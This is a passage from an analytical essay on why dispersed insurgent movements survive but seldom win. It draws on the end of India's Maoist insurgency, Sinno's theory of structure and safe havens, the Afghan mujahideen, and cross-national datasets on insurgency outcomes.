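India's Maoists are also called Naxalites, after Naxalbari, a village in West Bengal where a peasant revolt began in 1967. Police crushed most of the original movement within a few years. Its successors moved into the forests of central India and recruited among tribal communities that had lost land and seen little of the state except its police and forest guards. The two largest groups merged in 2004.

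By 2010 there was Maoist violence in 96 districts of India. Srivastava (2026), in *End of the Red Corridor*, writes that close to 120 million people lived under a parallel armed order. The article strongly supports the government, and the figure seems high, since many people in districts with Maoist attacks never lived under Maoist rule. But the rebels did govern some areas. In Abujhmad, a large forest in Chhattisgarh, they ran village councils and training camps for years with little interference.

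These forests were a safe haven only because the state stayed out. The government gradually built roads, phone masts and police camps into them. It also recruited local men, including former rebels, into a force that knew the paths and the people, as Moscow had in Chechnya. Srivastava describes grants of up to 500,000 rupees for senior rebels who surrendered and 10,000 rupees a month for three years. Relatives passed on news of the offers, and state radio broadcast in tribal languages the stories of people who had accepted them.

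The Indian government set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for ending the Maoist insurgency. In spring 2025 thousands of police and troops surrounded the Karregutta hills, where the Maoists had bunkers and workshops, and killed 31 people in three weeks, by the official count. In May they killed the movement's general secretary, Nambala Keshava Rao, in Abujhmad. In October one of its top leaders surrendered with about 60 others, and in November police killed Madvi Hidma, its best-known field commander.

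Many of the others then surrendered. Police in Chhattisgarh counted about 1,800 surrenders between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Life after the gun* (2026). In neighbouring Odisha, webindia123's *27 hardcore Maoists eliminated, 78 surrendered in Odisha before March 31* (2026) reports a police count of nearly three surrenders for every death. Police have reason to overstate these numbers, and some of those who surrendered may have been villagers with minor roles. But the arrests and surrenders of known commanders leave little doubt that the organisation was breaking up.

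Chhattisgarh declared itself free of the insurgency on the deadline. That July, police in Jharkhand arrested Misir Besra, another top leader, and eight members who had been active in Jharkhand surrendered in Chhattisgarh (The Pioneer, *8 Naxalites surrender in Chhattisgarh*, 2026). Two more members, still active in an Odisha unit, surrendered in late November (IANS, *Chhattisgarh*, 2026). On 6 December, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in a post that India had no Maoist-affected districts left (IANS, *PM Modi's year-end card hails 'zero' Maoist-affected districts after 60-year wait*, 2026).

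The Maoists recovered from near-destruction in the 1970s, so a few survivors could in principle rebuild. They would find it harder now because the state has roads and police camps in the forests where their predecessors hid, and hundreds of former comrades can tell the police how they work.

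## Why dispersed movements find it hard to win

The secrecy that protects a movement split into cells also makes it hard to lead. Suppose its leaders want 60 cells to attack on the same night, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the police. If the leaders send the order to all 60, the police have a 45 per cent chance of learning of it, and if every cell has to reply, the risk of at least one message reaching them rises to 70 per cent. Leaders who understand this send few orders, so the cells mostly decide for themselves what to do.

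Cells that decide for themselves can ambush a patrol or rob a bank, but they could not call off a whole army's attack at the last moment, as Giap did at Dien Bien Phu.

### Sinno's theory of structure and safe havens

Sinno (2011), a political scientist who had interviewed field commanders in the Afghan wars, built a theory on this trade-off in *Armed groups' organizational structure and their strategic options*. He starts from the point that organisations, rather than peoples, classes or religions, fight wars, and that to win they have to coordinate, recruit, keep discipline and handle information better than their rivals.

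Sinno calls an organisation centralised if its top leaders control strategy, appointments, money, communications and punishment, and decentralised if field commanders or village leaders settle these matters for their own areas. Patronage is a looser tie, in which the patron supplies weapons or money and the client stays loyal for as long as the arrangement suits him. Sinno calls a rebel movement "multiple" if it has two to four independent organisations and "fragmented" if it has five or more.

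Centralisation is about who makes the decisions, so a dispersed force can in principle still obey a single headquarters. To do so, it needs couriers or radios, and the enemy hunts for both.

Sinno argues that the best structure depends on whether the organisation has a safe haven. He counts only havens inside the contested territory, because a foreign host can close its camps at any time, as Syria did to the PKK, or turn the rebels into a tool of its own policy. He summarises the theory in terms of an organisation's chances of survival:

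| | Centralised | Decentralised, patronage-based or multiple | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | Good | Poor | Poor |
| No safe haven | Poor | Good | Poor |

A centralised organisation has specialised branches that can't work alone, so without a haven an arrest or lost courier may stop several of them. It also depends on a few leaders. Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the head of the Maoist Shining Path, in 1992, and the insurgency never recovered. Sinno gives the capture of the PKK's leader, Öcalan, as another example, though the PKK survived it.

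Centralised rebels are also easier to isolate. In Malaya in the 1950s, the British identified the active communist fighters, cut them off from everyone else, and rewarded and protected the rest of the population. Sinno points out that police can fill in the names on one rigid organisation chart more easily than on several that keep changing. Decentralised units recruit among their own neighbours and use information where they find it, so losing a leader or a nearby unit harms them less.

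A decentralised organisation's resilience matters less once it has a haven. A centralised organisation can tax, train and plan there, then attack its rivals outside. A decentralised one tends to stay where it is, which gives its enemies time to recover. Its foreign backers may lose interest, or a better-coordinated rival may take over its territory. Fragmented groups do badly with or without a haven, because each is in effect a tiny centralised organisation that a competent government can destroy separately.

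A movement can gain or lose a haven while its structure stays the same. The Tamil Tigers ran a centralised army and administration inside a haven until the Sri Lankan army became strong enough to enter it, which left them with the structure that does worst without a haven. Sinno thinks a decentralised movement that gains a haven has to centralise or waste it.

### The work that needs a central command

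Sinno compares strategy to chess in which threads tie some of the pieces together, so a player may see a good move but be unable to make it.

The difficulty dispersed movements have in winning is clearest in campaigns with several steps, because these require some units to accept losses for the benefit of others, as in Giap's diversions during the Dien Bien Phu campaign. A commander who chooses his own fights and has to replace his own dead has little reason to lose men in a diversion for someone else, or to delay his attack for a month until the others are ready.

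Discipline is good inside small groups whose members know each other, but the movement's leaders have trouble controlling the groups themselves. If a commander robs travellers, for example, the leaders can cut off his money, but this has little effect if he raises his own. They can also expel him, but his men may leave with him.

Control of money makes a large difference. Dispersed movements can collect taxes, but whoever first collects the money decides how to spend it. Sinno cites the French political scientist Maurice Duverger, who found that organisations funded by their members' contributions are less centralised than those whose leaders control the funds, though Sinno adds that this isn't always true. Units that pay for themselves can keep going when the police arrest the treasurer, but leaders can't easily move those units' money to where it is needed for a decisive attack.

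Dispersed movements also struggle to train, since instructors and firing ranges need a place the enemy leaves alone. Fighters can learn to lay an ambush by doing it, but they can't learn to coordinate artillery that way. If a unit is destroyed, what it learned about a new police tactic may be lost too. Information that stays local is hard to intercept, but headquarters may never hear that the army has moved troops out of a garrison two valleys away.

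Making peace may be the hardest task for a dispersed movement. A government will make concessions only in return for promises that the other side can keep, and in a decentralised movement the most extreme commander can break a truce for everyone. The leader then has to disown some of his fighters or pretend that he approved. In southern Sudan, Joseph Lagu first had to take control of the Anya Nya rebels, which he managed partly because Israel sent all its aid through him. He then made peace with the government in 1972, and it lasted eleven years.

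Such settlements are rare. Sinno looked at 41 conflicts in the Americas, the Middle East and North Africa between 1945 and 2001, all longer than three years, and found only two with a settlement that lasted more than ten years. He thinks structure is part of the reason. A centralised movement can keep a bargain, but if it has no haven, the government expects to beat it and sees no need to negotiate. A decentralised movement is harder to beat but can't keep its side of a deal. The count alone doesn't establish this, since governments have other reasons to refuse compromise with rebels of any kind.

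### The Afghan mujahideen before and after 1989

The Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to keep a communist government in power, and left in February 1989. The Afghan resistance fighters, the mujahideen, belonged mostly to seven parties with headquarters in Peshawar, Pakistan. The United States, Pakistan and other backers gave weapons to the parties, which passed them to commanders inside Afghanistan. Many of these commanders were clients in Sinno's sense, who had joined a party for its supplies and could move to another.

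A party leader's standing depended on how many commanders he had and how strong they were. The commanders wanted to keep Soviet troops and Kabul's officials out of their valleys, and they owed their importance to the war. A leader who made a deal with Moscow would have lost his commanders to the other six parties. If all seven leaders had made the deal together, the commanders could have formed new parties. Sinno calls this a "lock-up" because it was in everyone's personal interest to keep fighting, whatever the leaders preferred.

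The mujahideen's allies faced the same obstacle. After the Geneva Accords of 1988 set the terms of the Soviet withdrawal, the United States and Pakistan pressed the mujahideen parties to respect those terms and join a coalition with the Kabul government. The parties' leaders refused, and commanders attacked Soviet troops until the last day of the occupation, although Moscow threatened to halt the withdrawal.

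Individual commanders were more flexible than the parties. Ahmad Shah Massoud, one of the best known, agreed to a truce with the Soviets for his own valley in 1983 and used the time to expand elsewhere. *Afghanistan* (Thornton, 2009), a review of Sinno's book on these wars, concludes that outsiders could buy Afghan groups, but only for a limited time. The Soviets could therefore secure a year of quiet in one valley but couldn't end the war through such deals.

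The Soviet withdrawal left much of the countryside as a safe haven, and by Sinno's reasoning the mujahideen now needed one army under one command. The arrangement that had kept their leaders from surrendering also kept them from building such an army, because a leader who ordered his commanders to leave their valleys and march on Kabul under someone else's officers would have lost their support. In March 1989 several groups attacked Jalalabad, a city near the Pakistani border, with little coordination, and the government held the city. President Mohammad Najibullah stayed in power until April 1992. According to McMaster's (2008) review of *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond*, Sinno considers the failure to centralise the main reason Najibullah lasted so long.

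Soviet aid is a rival explanation. Moscow kept sending Najibullah weapons, fuel and food until the end of 1991. His government fell within four months, after Abdul Rashid Dostum, a militia commander in the north, changed sides. The mujahideen were still not a united army. Their disunity probably explains much of their failure in 1989 and 1990, when the Soviet troops had gone and the government looked weak, but the end of Soviet aid better explains their success in 1992.

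The aftermath fits Sinno's theory more closely. According to the summary on his academic website, only two mujahideen organisations, both centralised, kept competing seriously for power, while most of the others disintegrated. Massoud led one and his rival Gulbuddin Hekmatyar led the other. Their fighting wrecked much of Kabul before the Taliban, who were also centralised, took the city in 1996.

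### The terrorist's dilemma

Leaders who want more control than the Peshawar parties had must track what their members do, and the police can use any written records against the group. In *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), Shapiro studies how the tools covert groups use to manage their members also make the groups easier to attack.

Leaders of a dispersed movement have to manage members who steal, disagree about targets, or kill more people than the leaders think wise. The leaders are usually far away and can't tell whether an attack failed because of bad luck or because somebody pocketed the money. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote a letter complaining that an explosives expert had received 75,000 rupees for his family's tickets to Egypt, booked seats for 40,000 and kept the rest. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*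 (Shapiro and Siegel 2012) quotes the letter and treats the dispute as one of many.

ETA suffered badly because it kept written records. In November 1986 French police found a large store of its documents at the Sokoa chair factory, close to the Spanish border. The papers described ETA's internal organisation in detail, and the French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. Yet one of ETA's top leaders was carrying a chart of the group's structure when French police caught him the next year.

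Al-Qaeda's successor in Iraq, which later became Islamic State, knew the danger as well. Shapiro and Siegel examined 109 of the group's documents that American-led forces had captured near Sinjar, on the Syrian border, in October 2007. One set of rules required two signatures for every payment, one to confirm that a member had received the money and another to show how he had spent it. Forms listed fighters' names, arrival dates, and whether each had come to fight or to die in a suicide attack. Under one memo, local managers had to send their information to headquarters weekly on a flash drive and, because of the security risk, keep no copies. The group had a reason to take these risks, since looting by its members was turning Iraqis against it.

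Shapiro and Siegel use a mathematical model to explain why a leader might accept the danger. The leader has two operatives, one fairly good and one who steals all the money he gets, and can observe only whether each attack succeeds. If nobody remembers past results, even the better operative has no reason to behave, so he steals everything too and no attack succeeds. If the leader can remember the previous attack, he can punish a failure by giving the next attack to the thief, then go back to the better operative. With the values they chose, fear of being passed over makes the better operative's attacks succeed 88 per cent of the time. He carries out about nine attacks in ten, so 78 per cent of all attacks succeed. The threat works only if the operatives can check that the leader is following his rule, which means more people have to know the record.

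A small cell can memorise such a record, but the record is lost when members die or go to prison, and prisoners can reveal it to their captors. A larger organisation needs to keep the record on paper or electronically.

Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of 32 violent underground groups, from nineteenth-century Russian revolutionaries to modern Islamists. Of the memoirs, 57 described serious problems of control, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned records or monitoring that could have helped the police. The last figure is probably too low, since few people who write about their life underground say much about paperwork. The memoirs show that covert groups often keep a hierarchy while they hide and accept some of the losses it brings.

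### How Sinno tested the theory

In the last chapter of his book, Sinno tested the theory on ethnic, revolutionary and separatist conflicts that lasted more than three years in North Africa, the Middle East and Latin America after the Second World War. His website lists 134 organisations in 42 conflicts, while McMaster gives 133 in 41. Schrodt (2010), in another review of *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond*, describes an analysis of 111 organisations in 42 conflicts. Schrodt's figure may be lower because one of Sinno's two measures of survival excludes settlements and unfinished wars.

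Sinno's *Codebook for the Organizing to Win dataset* scores an organisation 1 for survival if it was still a significant rival when the conflict ended, and 0 if it wasn't. A second survival measure also gives a 1 to organisations that reached a settlement or were still fighting. For "fit", an organisation scores 1 if it was centralised and had a haven, or if it was neither centralised nor fragmented and had no haven. All others score 0. Sinno then used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The codebook also covers other factors that might affect survival, including foreign aid, terrain, natural resources and population.

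Sinno reports that the results confirmed his theory. Schrodt thought they supported it "at least weakly", and doubted that standard methods could reveal much about such varied cases when the factors are so closely connected. Lefebvre (2010), also reviewing *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond*, found the theory convincing for Afghanistan but weaker elsewhere.

The sample has other weaknesses. It includes governments as well as rebels. Governments are usually centralised, control territory and often survive, so they could account for part of any link between fit and survival unless Sinno controlled for them. The codebook has a variable for this. The three-year minimum leaves out movements that governments destroyed quickly, such as Guevara's last band, which lasted eleven months in Bolivia. Classification also involves judgement. The mujahideen had seven parties, so by Sinno's cut-off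 they were fragmented and should have done badly, but he treats them as a resilient movement held together by patronage.

Sinno measures survival, which is the main limitation of his statistics for explaining who wins. A movement such as the New People's Army, which has fought for 57 years without taking power, would count as a success on the broader measure. Dickson (2009), in his review of *Organizations at War in Afghanistan and Beyond*, quotes Sinno's view that an organisation that outlasts every rival's ability to challenge it "practically wins the conflict". That is reasonable for an organisation with no serious rivals left, but under the codebook an organisation can count as a survivor while it still has them. The statistics are therefore evidence about why dispersed movements last, while the argument that dispersal stops them from winning depends more on the Afghan case and the reasoning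 about command.

### Whether structure is the cause

A loose structure, like dispersal, may be a result of weakness. A movement that is already winning can take a region from the government, which gives it both a haven and the means to build a central command. The "fit" between haven and central command would then partly reflect earlier success.

Sinno argues that rebels in places with strong clan or village ties tend to build loose organisations on top of them, while organisers in cities and refugee camps, where such ties are weaker, can build tighter ones. On this view, the mujahideen were decentralised because much of rural Afghanistan was, whether or not they were losing. After 1989 the same parties, with much the same structure, faced a weaker enemy and still took three years to capture the capital. This suggests that their structure may have held them back, but Soviet aid to the Afghan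 government prevents a clean comparison.

Some researchers also doubt that dispersal protects movements as well as Sinno thinks. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008), in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, argue that clandestine networks are often less adaptable and resilient than people claim, and that al-Qaeda risked losing its unity and ability to act together as it became more of a network. *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment*, a study of Noordin Top's terrorist network in Indonesia, notes that scholars have found mixed evidence on whether secrecy pushes such groups to decentralise. If loose networks can also be fragile, a movement that gives up central command may gain little safety.

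Sinno thinks a movement can win without a haven. The government may collapse first, or an occupier may leave, as France left Algeria. A dispersed movement can be ready for that moment but has little power to bring it about on its own schedule. Some movements have a structure between the extremes. *Partisan Intervention and the Transformation of Afghanistan's Civil War* (Sinno 2015) describes how the Taliban after 2005 let local commanders raise money and plan attacks under the supervision of officials appointed by the leadership. The leaders were in Pakistan, mostly out of their enemies' reach, in the kind of foreign haven that Sinno had thought was rarely safe for long.

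## What the counts of insurgencies show

Sinno's data cover three regions and measure survival. Other researchers have counted civil wars worldwide since the 1940s and recorded how long each lasted and who won. Their counts are the best check on whether movements such as the New People's Army are typical. These researchers agree that insurgencies tend to be long, but their estimates of how often insurgents win range from about one in ten to nearly one in two.

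### Irregular and conventional civil wars

In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) sorted civil wars by how the two sides fought. In an irregular war, lightly armed rebels use guerrilla methods against a stronger regular army. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines. Their third category covers wars such as Liberia's, in which the state was so weak that both sides were little more than militias.

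Their main dataset covers 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They count a war as an incumbent victory if the government destroyed the rebels or if the war ended without political concessions. They count it as a draw if the government granted some of the rebels' demands in a settlement, and as a rebel victory if it granted all or nearly all of them. A movement that stops fighting and gets nothing therefore counts as beaten, even if it survives with its members.

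| Type of war | Average length | Incumbent won | Draw | Rebels won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 113 months | 66% | 22% | 11% |
| Conventional | 40 months | 38% | About 22% | About 40% |

These averages leave out wars that had not ended. With an allowance for those, irregular wars average 140 months and conventional ones 44.

Irregular wars might last longer for reasons unrelated to how the rebels fight. Many took place during the Cold War, when the superpowers armed both sides. Balcells and Kalyvas therefore ran regressions that controlled for foreign support, the end of the Cold War, the size of the state's army, and the country's income, population, terrain and ethnic make-up. Irregular wars still lasted about two and a half times as long as conventional ones. In a second dataset, which covers 1946 to 2008 and includes any conflict that killed more than 100 people in a year, they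 lasted a little over twice as long.

The evidence on who wins is weaker. In the first dataset, after similar adjustments, the odds of a rebel victory were about four times as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones. In the second, they were about two and a half times as high, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Rebel victories in irregular wars are so rare that a few coding decisions can change the estimate. Rebels won 11 per cent of the 78 irregular wars in the first dataset, which is only eight or nine victories.

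One part of the outcome result did hold up in both datasets. The odds of a government victory were about a third as high in conventional wars as in irregular ones. Many of the wars that governments do not win end in draws, so the evidence that governments do well against guerrillas is stronger than the evidence that guerrillas win less often than other rebels.

The same regressions cast doubt on the idea that guerrillas win by outlasting the government. With each extra year of war, the odds of an incumbent victory were about a tenth lower and the odds of a draw about a tenth higher, but the odds of a rebel victory did not detectably change. Balcells and Kalyvas think people came to see guerrilla war as the ideal weapon of the weak because of Lawrence's writing and a few famous cases, such as China, Cuba and Vietnam. They also suspect that observers mistook long wars for successful ones.

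### RAND's 89 insurgencies

Ben Connable and Martin Libicki found a much more even split between government and insurgent wins in *How Insurgencies End*, a 2010 study for RAND, an American research organisation. They started from a list of 127 insurgencies by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, dropped 51 that had more in common with coups or brief uprisings, and added others, mostly recent. They judged that governments had won 28 of the resulting 89 and insurgents 26. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were still going on when they collected the data in 2006.

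Connable and Libicki found that the median insurgency lasted ten years and concluded that time slightly favours the government. Their figures give the eventual outcomes of insurgencies that reached a given age.

| Insurgencies that lasted at least | Government won | Mixed outcome | Insurgents won | Unfinished in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 28 | 19 | 26 | 16 |
| 10 years | 17 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
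| 16 years | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 years | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The government's advantage in insurgencies that had lasted 20 years is based on only 12 finished wars. It also conflicts with Balcells and Kalyvas's finding that governments become less likely to win as a war goes on. But neither study found that insurgents' chances of outright victory improve with time.

Outside support made the largest difference in the RAND data. Among the 54 insurgencies with a clear winner, the results were:

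| Outside support for the insurgents | Insurgents won | Government won |
|---|---|---|
| From a state, and it continued | 19 | 3 |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 |
| Only from others, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 |
| None | 1 | 12 |

RAND reports two insurgent victories for every defeat among groups that had a state sponsor at any point, and one victory for every four defeats among those that lost their sponsor. Some of the difference probably arises because foreign governments have good reason to stop paying rebels they expect to lose, so a coming defeat can cause the withdrawal as well as result from it. Greece is better evidence that losing a sponsor does harm, because Tito cut off the communists there over his quarrel with Stalin.

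Insurgents with sanctuary also won more often. They won 23 of 52 wars, while those without it won three of 22. RAND describes these as decided wars, but the totals are too large for that and seem to include mixed outcomes. RAND concluded that insurgencies rarely survive or succeed without sanctuary, and that sanctuary inside the country may be as valuable as a willing foreign host. Insurgents whose hosts simply could not expel them did no better than average, so some of the apparent benefit of sanctuary may come from the money and weapons that a willing host also provides.

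The evidence on organisation is thinner. Hierarchical groups won 20 wars and lost 18, while networked groups won three and lost seven. If two of those seven had won, the two kinds of group would have had almost the same record. The coders also had to fit complicated movements into one category, so they counted the Chechens, who had both a central command and scattered village militias, as a network. Connable and Libicki acknowledge that weak insurgents may become networks because they cannot enforce a hierarchy. The same doubt applies to Sinno's results.

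The insurgents' goals mattered more than their organisation. Those who fought for independence from a colonial power, or for majority rule, won eight wars and lost one, the Mau Mau rising in Kenya. Those who fought for secession or autonomy won six and lost 13. Guerrillas were common in both groups, so their methods can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a colonial power could withdraw to its own country, as the French did from Indochina.

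### Shelter and numbers

In *How Rebels Win (and Why They Lose)*, Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing survival and power separately. They followed 247 rebel groups between 1975 and 2014, recording every year in which a group's fight with the government killed at least 25 people. For each of those years, they estimated how many armed fighters the group had and scored the safety of its shelter inside the country, which could be a mountain base, a friendly village or a set of safe houses. A group scored 2 if the government mostly left its shelter alone, 1 if the government was attacking it, and 0 if the group had no lasting shelter.

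Groups with safer shelter were much less likely to be defeated, but to win or gain concessions they needed both safe shelter and a large force. Both results held when Aronson and colleagues looked only at guerrilla wars. Among rebellions that lasted at least a year, they found no link between a war's length and how well the rebels did. Most groups ended with no concessions, and the most common outcome was that the fighting died down without an outright defeat.

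This fits Mao and Guevara's view that guerrillas who avoid destruction still have to build an army. But Aronson and colleagues' scoring of shelter probably exaggerates its effect. They gave a group 0 only if they had evidence that the government had overrun its bases or driven it out of the places where it lived. A group in that position is already losing, so the score partly measures the defeat it is supposed to predict. Similarly, a large force may be a sign that a movement is winning, since people prefer to join the likely victor.

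Seth Jones and Martin Libicki found that size mattered among terrorist groups too, though most are far smaller than the insurgencies in RAND's count. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), they studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 had ended other than by splintering. Of those 268, 43 per cent had moved into politics, 40 per cent had been stopped by police and intelligence work, 10 per cent had won, and 7 per cent had been defeated by military force. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won, while more than a quarter of those with over 10,000 did.

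Detectives are therefore a much greater danger to small hidden groups than soldiers are. The large share of groups that moved into politics is harder to interpret, because some had gained part of what they wanted and others, such as M-19, had given up on taking power by force.

### Terrorism and foreign hosts

Movements that hold no territory often turn to terrorism, because a few people can bomb a market that they could never occupy. *Do Terrorists Win?* (Virginia Page Fortna, 2015) compared rebels who deliberately attacked civilians at random with rebels who did not, in civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Wars that involved terrorism lasted longer, but the rebels who used it were less likely to achieve their political aims. Connable and Libicki likewise found that indiscriminate terrorism was associated with defeat. Desperate rebels may be the most likely to use terrorism, and Fortna tried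 to allow for this, but desperation is hard to measure.

David Carter's *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012), a study of state support for terrorist groups, complicates the evidence that sanctuary helps. It found that a safe haven from a sponsor raised the risk that the group's target would eliminate the group by force. Carter argues that the sponsor knows where the group is and, if the target threatens the sponsor, can protect itself by revealing the location.

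Carter's result and RAND's can both be right. The insurgencies RAND studied were large, and many kept most of their fighters in the country they were fighting over, so a foreign host could not betray them all. A small group that lives entirely in one foreign city is much easier to betray. The PKK had features of both: losing its Syrian haven led to Öcalan's capture, but most of its fighters were elsewhere and carried on.

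### Why the estimates of victory differ

Stoker's *Six Reasons Insurgencies Lose* cites a Dupuy Institute count of 63 insurgencies since the Second World War, of which insurgents won 41 per cent. That is almost four times Balcells and Kalyvas's figure for irregular wars. Estimates for all civil wars vary too. Rebels won about 10 per cent of those that ended after 1945 according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, 21 per cent according to the Correlates of War project, and up to a third in the highest estimate.

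Part of the disagreement is about what to divide by. RAND counted 26 insurgent victories, which is 29 per cent of all 89 insurgencies, 36 per cent of the 73 that had finished, and 48 per cent of the 54 with a clear winner. Someone could make insurgents look strong or weak by choosing among these percentages.

The choice of wars also matters. Balcells and Kalyvas's 11 per cent leaves out conventional wars. Combining their irregular and conventional wars would raise the rebels' share to about 22 per cent, close to the Correlates of War figure. Connable and Libicki included some wars between regular armies, among them Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria, and the wars for independence and majority rule that insurgents nearly always won.

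Datasets with lower death thresholds include more small rebellions, few of which win. The choice of threshold can even reverse a trend. In the Uppsala data, which include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year, rebel victories fell from 13 per cent of endings during the Cold War to 4 per cent afterwards. Balcells and Kalyvas counted only wars with at least 1,000 deaths and found that, other things being equal, rebel victories became more likely after 1990. Thresholds also affect how long conflicts appear to last. The median conflict lasted four years in Aronson and colleagues' data and ten in RAND's, partly because Aronson and colleagues treated a conflict as over once it killed fewer than 25 people in a year. A movement that survives by avoiding combat can drop out of such a dataset while it is still organised.

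Researchers also disagree about what counts as a win. Connable and Libicki note that governments lost in Algeria and South Africa even though they had beaten or suppressed the insurgents' fighters. Judged only by the fighting, both wars would have been counted as government wins. Aronson and colleagues classify the outcome as "favourable" to a movement whether it takes the capital or wins a few government posts.

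Finally, counts go out of date. In 2006, RAND listed the insurgencies in Sri Lanka and Afghanistan and the Maoist insurgency in India as unfinished. Governments have since prevailed in Sri Lanka and India, while the Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

The 11 per cent figure is the most relevant to a movement deciding whether to disperse, because it comes closest to counting only movements that were still fighting as guerrillas. The 41 per cent figure is a better measure of how often governments lose to insurgents of any kind.

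### Whether dispersal is the cause

Balcells and Kalyvas define irregular wars partly by the rebels' being weaker than the state. They checked their categories against data on the size of rebel forces and found that rebels in conventional wars tend to have much larger forces. Comparing irregular wars with conventional ones therefore largely means comparing weak rebels with strong ones, and Balcells and Kalyvas explain the outcomes by the two sides' relative military strength. To show that dispersal itself keeps movements from winning, a researcher would need to compare dispersed rebels with weak rebels who massed anyway, and most of those lose too, as Giap did at Vinh Yen.

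Rebels fighting an irregular war can also hold territory. Mao's guerrillas and India's Maoists governed large areas. In *Rebels without a Territory*, Luis de la Calle and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca (2012) separated conflicts in which rebels controlled land from those in which they worked entirely underground. They found that underground conflicts tend to break out in richer countries, where the state is strong enough to keep rebels from holding any ground. Underground rebels have poor prospects partly because they face such strong states.

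Recent work treats holding territory as a choice rebels make, which makes simple comparisons even less reliable. According to *The Tyranny of Supply* (2024), control of territory is hard to achieve and exposes rebels to attack, so they seek it where it gives them dependable supplies, for example from valuable minerals that are easy to extract. If the rebels who hold land also have a mine that pays for weapons, the money could explain their success.

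In *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) identify a related problem in research on violence against civilians. Armed groups bargain over who controls a place, often without speaking, and rebels who expect to lose a battle may leave before it starts. In African data for 2019 to 2023, about a third of changes in control took place without violence. Because control partly reflects what each side expects from a fight, a regression that treats it as an independent cause will give misleading results. Kikuta and colleagues reanalysed a well-known study of more than 12,000 hamlets in Vietnam and found that a plausible amount of this bias could account for much of the study's result. They didn't study who wins wars, but research on territory and victory has the same weakness.

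To study outcomes, Balcells and Kalyvas classified each war by how the two sides were fighting at the end, so a war that rebels began as guerrillas and won with a conventional army counts as conventional. This suits a test of whether movements win while still dispersed, but it understates how often movements that started out dispersed went on to win. Only 12 wars changed type, though, and even if all 12 had begun as guerrilla wars and ended in rebel victory, rebels would have won only about a quarter of the wars that began that way.

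Unusually capable guerrillas provide the best evidence that weakness isn't the whole explanation. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, a 2025 article, compares revolutionary socialist rebels with others. The socialists fought robust irregular wars that lasted longer and killed more people in battle, but they did not win more often. The article's explanation is that the governments they threatened mobilised just as strongly against them. Greater capability seems mostly to bring guerrillas a longer and bloodier war. That could be because guerrilla methods can't completely defeat a government, or because revolutionaries frighten governments and their allies into fighting harder.

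### Rebellions too small to count

Most researchers count a rebellion only if it has killed a certain number of people. Janet Lewis (2020), in *How Insurgency Begins*, traced 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda after 1986 and found that most collapsed before they had killed enough people to appear in the usual datasets. Connable and Libicki acknowledge the same gap in their list. They cite an estimate that every Latin American uprising on the Cuban model failed, some so completely that not even their names survived.

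In Aronson and colleagues' data, which use a low threshold for inclusion, about 45 per cent of rebellions ended within a year, a few of them because the rebels won.

These missing cases could greatly change the figures on how long movements last. Suppose that 100 movements disperse and 60 collapse within six months without entering any dataset. The other 40 last 113 months on average, and 11 per cent of them win. The average for all 100 is then about 49 months, not much more than the 40 months for conventional wars, and only four or five of the 100 win. The figure of 60 is invented, but the example shows how known guerrilla movements could have a long average life even if most attempts to start one fail quickly.

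Conventional rebellions are less likely to go uncounted, because they kill people faster. In Balcells and Kalyvas's main dataset they average about 3,000 battle deaths a month, compared with about 1,250 in irregular wars, so even a brief one usually passes the threshold. Balcells and Kalyvas deliberately exclude some quick failures that didn't involve dispersal, such as coups that collapse in a day. On balance, the missing cases probably make dispersal look more effective for survival than it is. Hiding seems to protect movements that already have shelter, money and some local support much better than it protects small groups that have just armed themselves.

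### How long wars last and how they end

A short war can end with the rebel movement intact. Conventional wars are short partly because rebels win so many of them, and a movement that wins in three years has survived. Balcells and Kalyvas's averages give a rough yearly rate for each outcome if we divide the share of wars that ended that way by the average length.

| Outcomes per 100 years of war | Incumbent victories | Draws | Rebel victories |
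|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular wars | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Conventional wars | 11 | 7 | 12 |

In any year, guerrillas were about 40 per cent less likely to lose than conventional rebels and about 90 per cent less likely to win. These rates are not adjusted for the rebels' strength. Some guerrillas who lost still survived as organisations, so dispersal may protect movements more than the table suggests.

The link between irregular war and long wars is strong, since it appears in two datasets and remains after adjustment for many other differences between countries. The link between irregular war and rebel defeat is weaker because, although governments win most irregular wars, the comparison of rebel victories involves very few cases, and the rebels in irregular wars were usually the weaker ones to begin with. None of these counts shows that a weak movement would have done better if it had massed its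 fighters and defended a town.

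## How some dispersed movements took power

A few movements that began as scattered guerrillas ended up governing. The Chinese communists built an army that beat the government's in open battle. In Cuba and Afghanistan, the government's forces collapsed before the insurgents had defeated most of them. The French left Algeria although they were winning the fighting. Syria's rebels reached Damascus from territory they had openly held for years, so their case tests whether movements need to disperse at all.

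### China: losing one base and building others

By 1931 the communists ruled a large base in the hills of southern Jiangxi, in south-eastern China. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government attacked it four times before the summer of 1933. Each time, the Red Army let the Nationalist columns enter the base and massed its troops against one of them.

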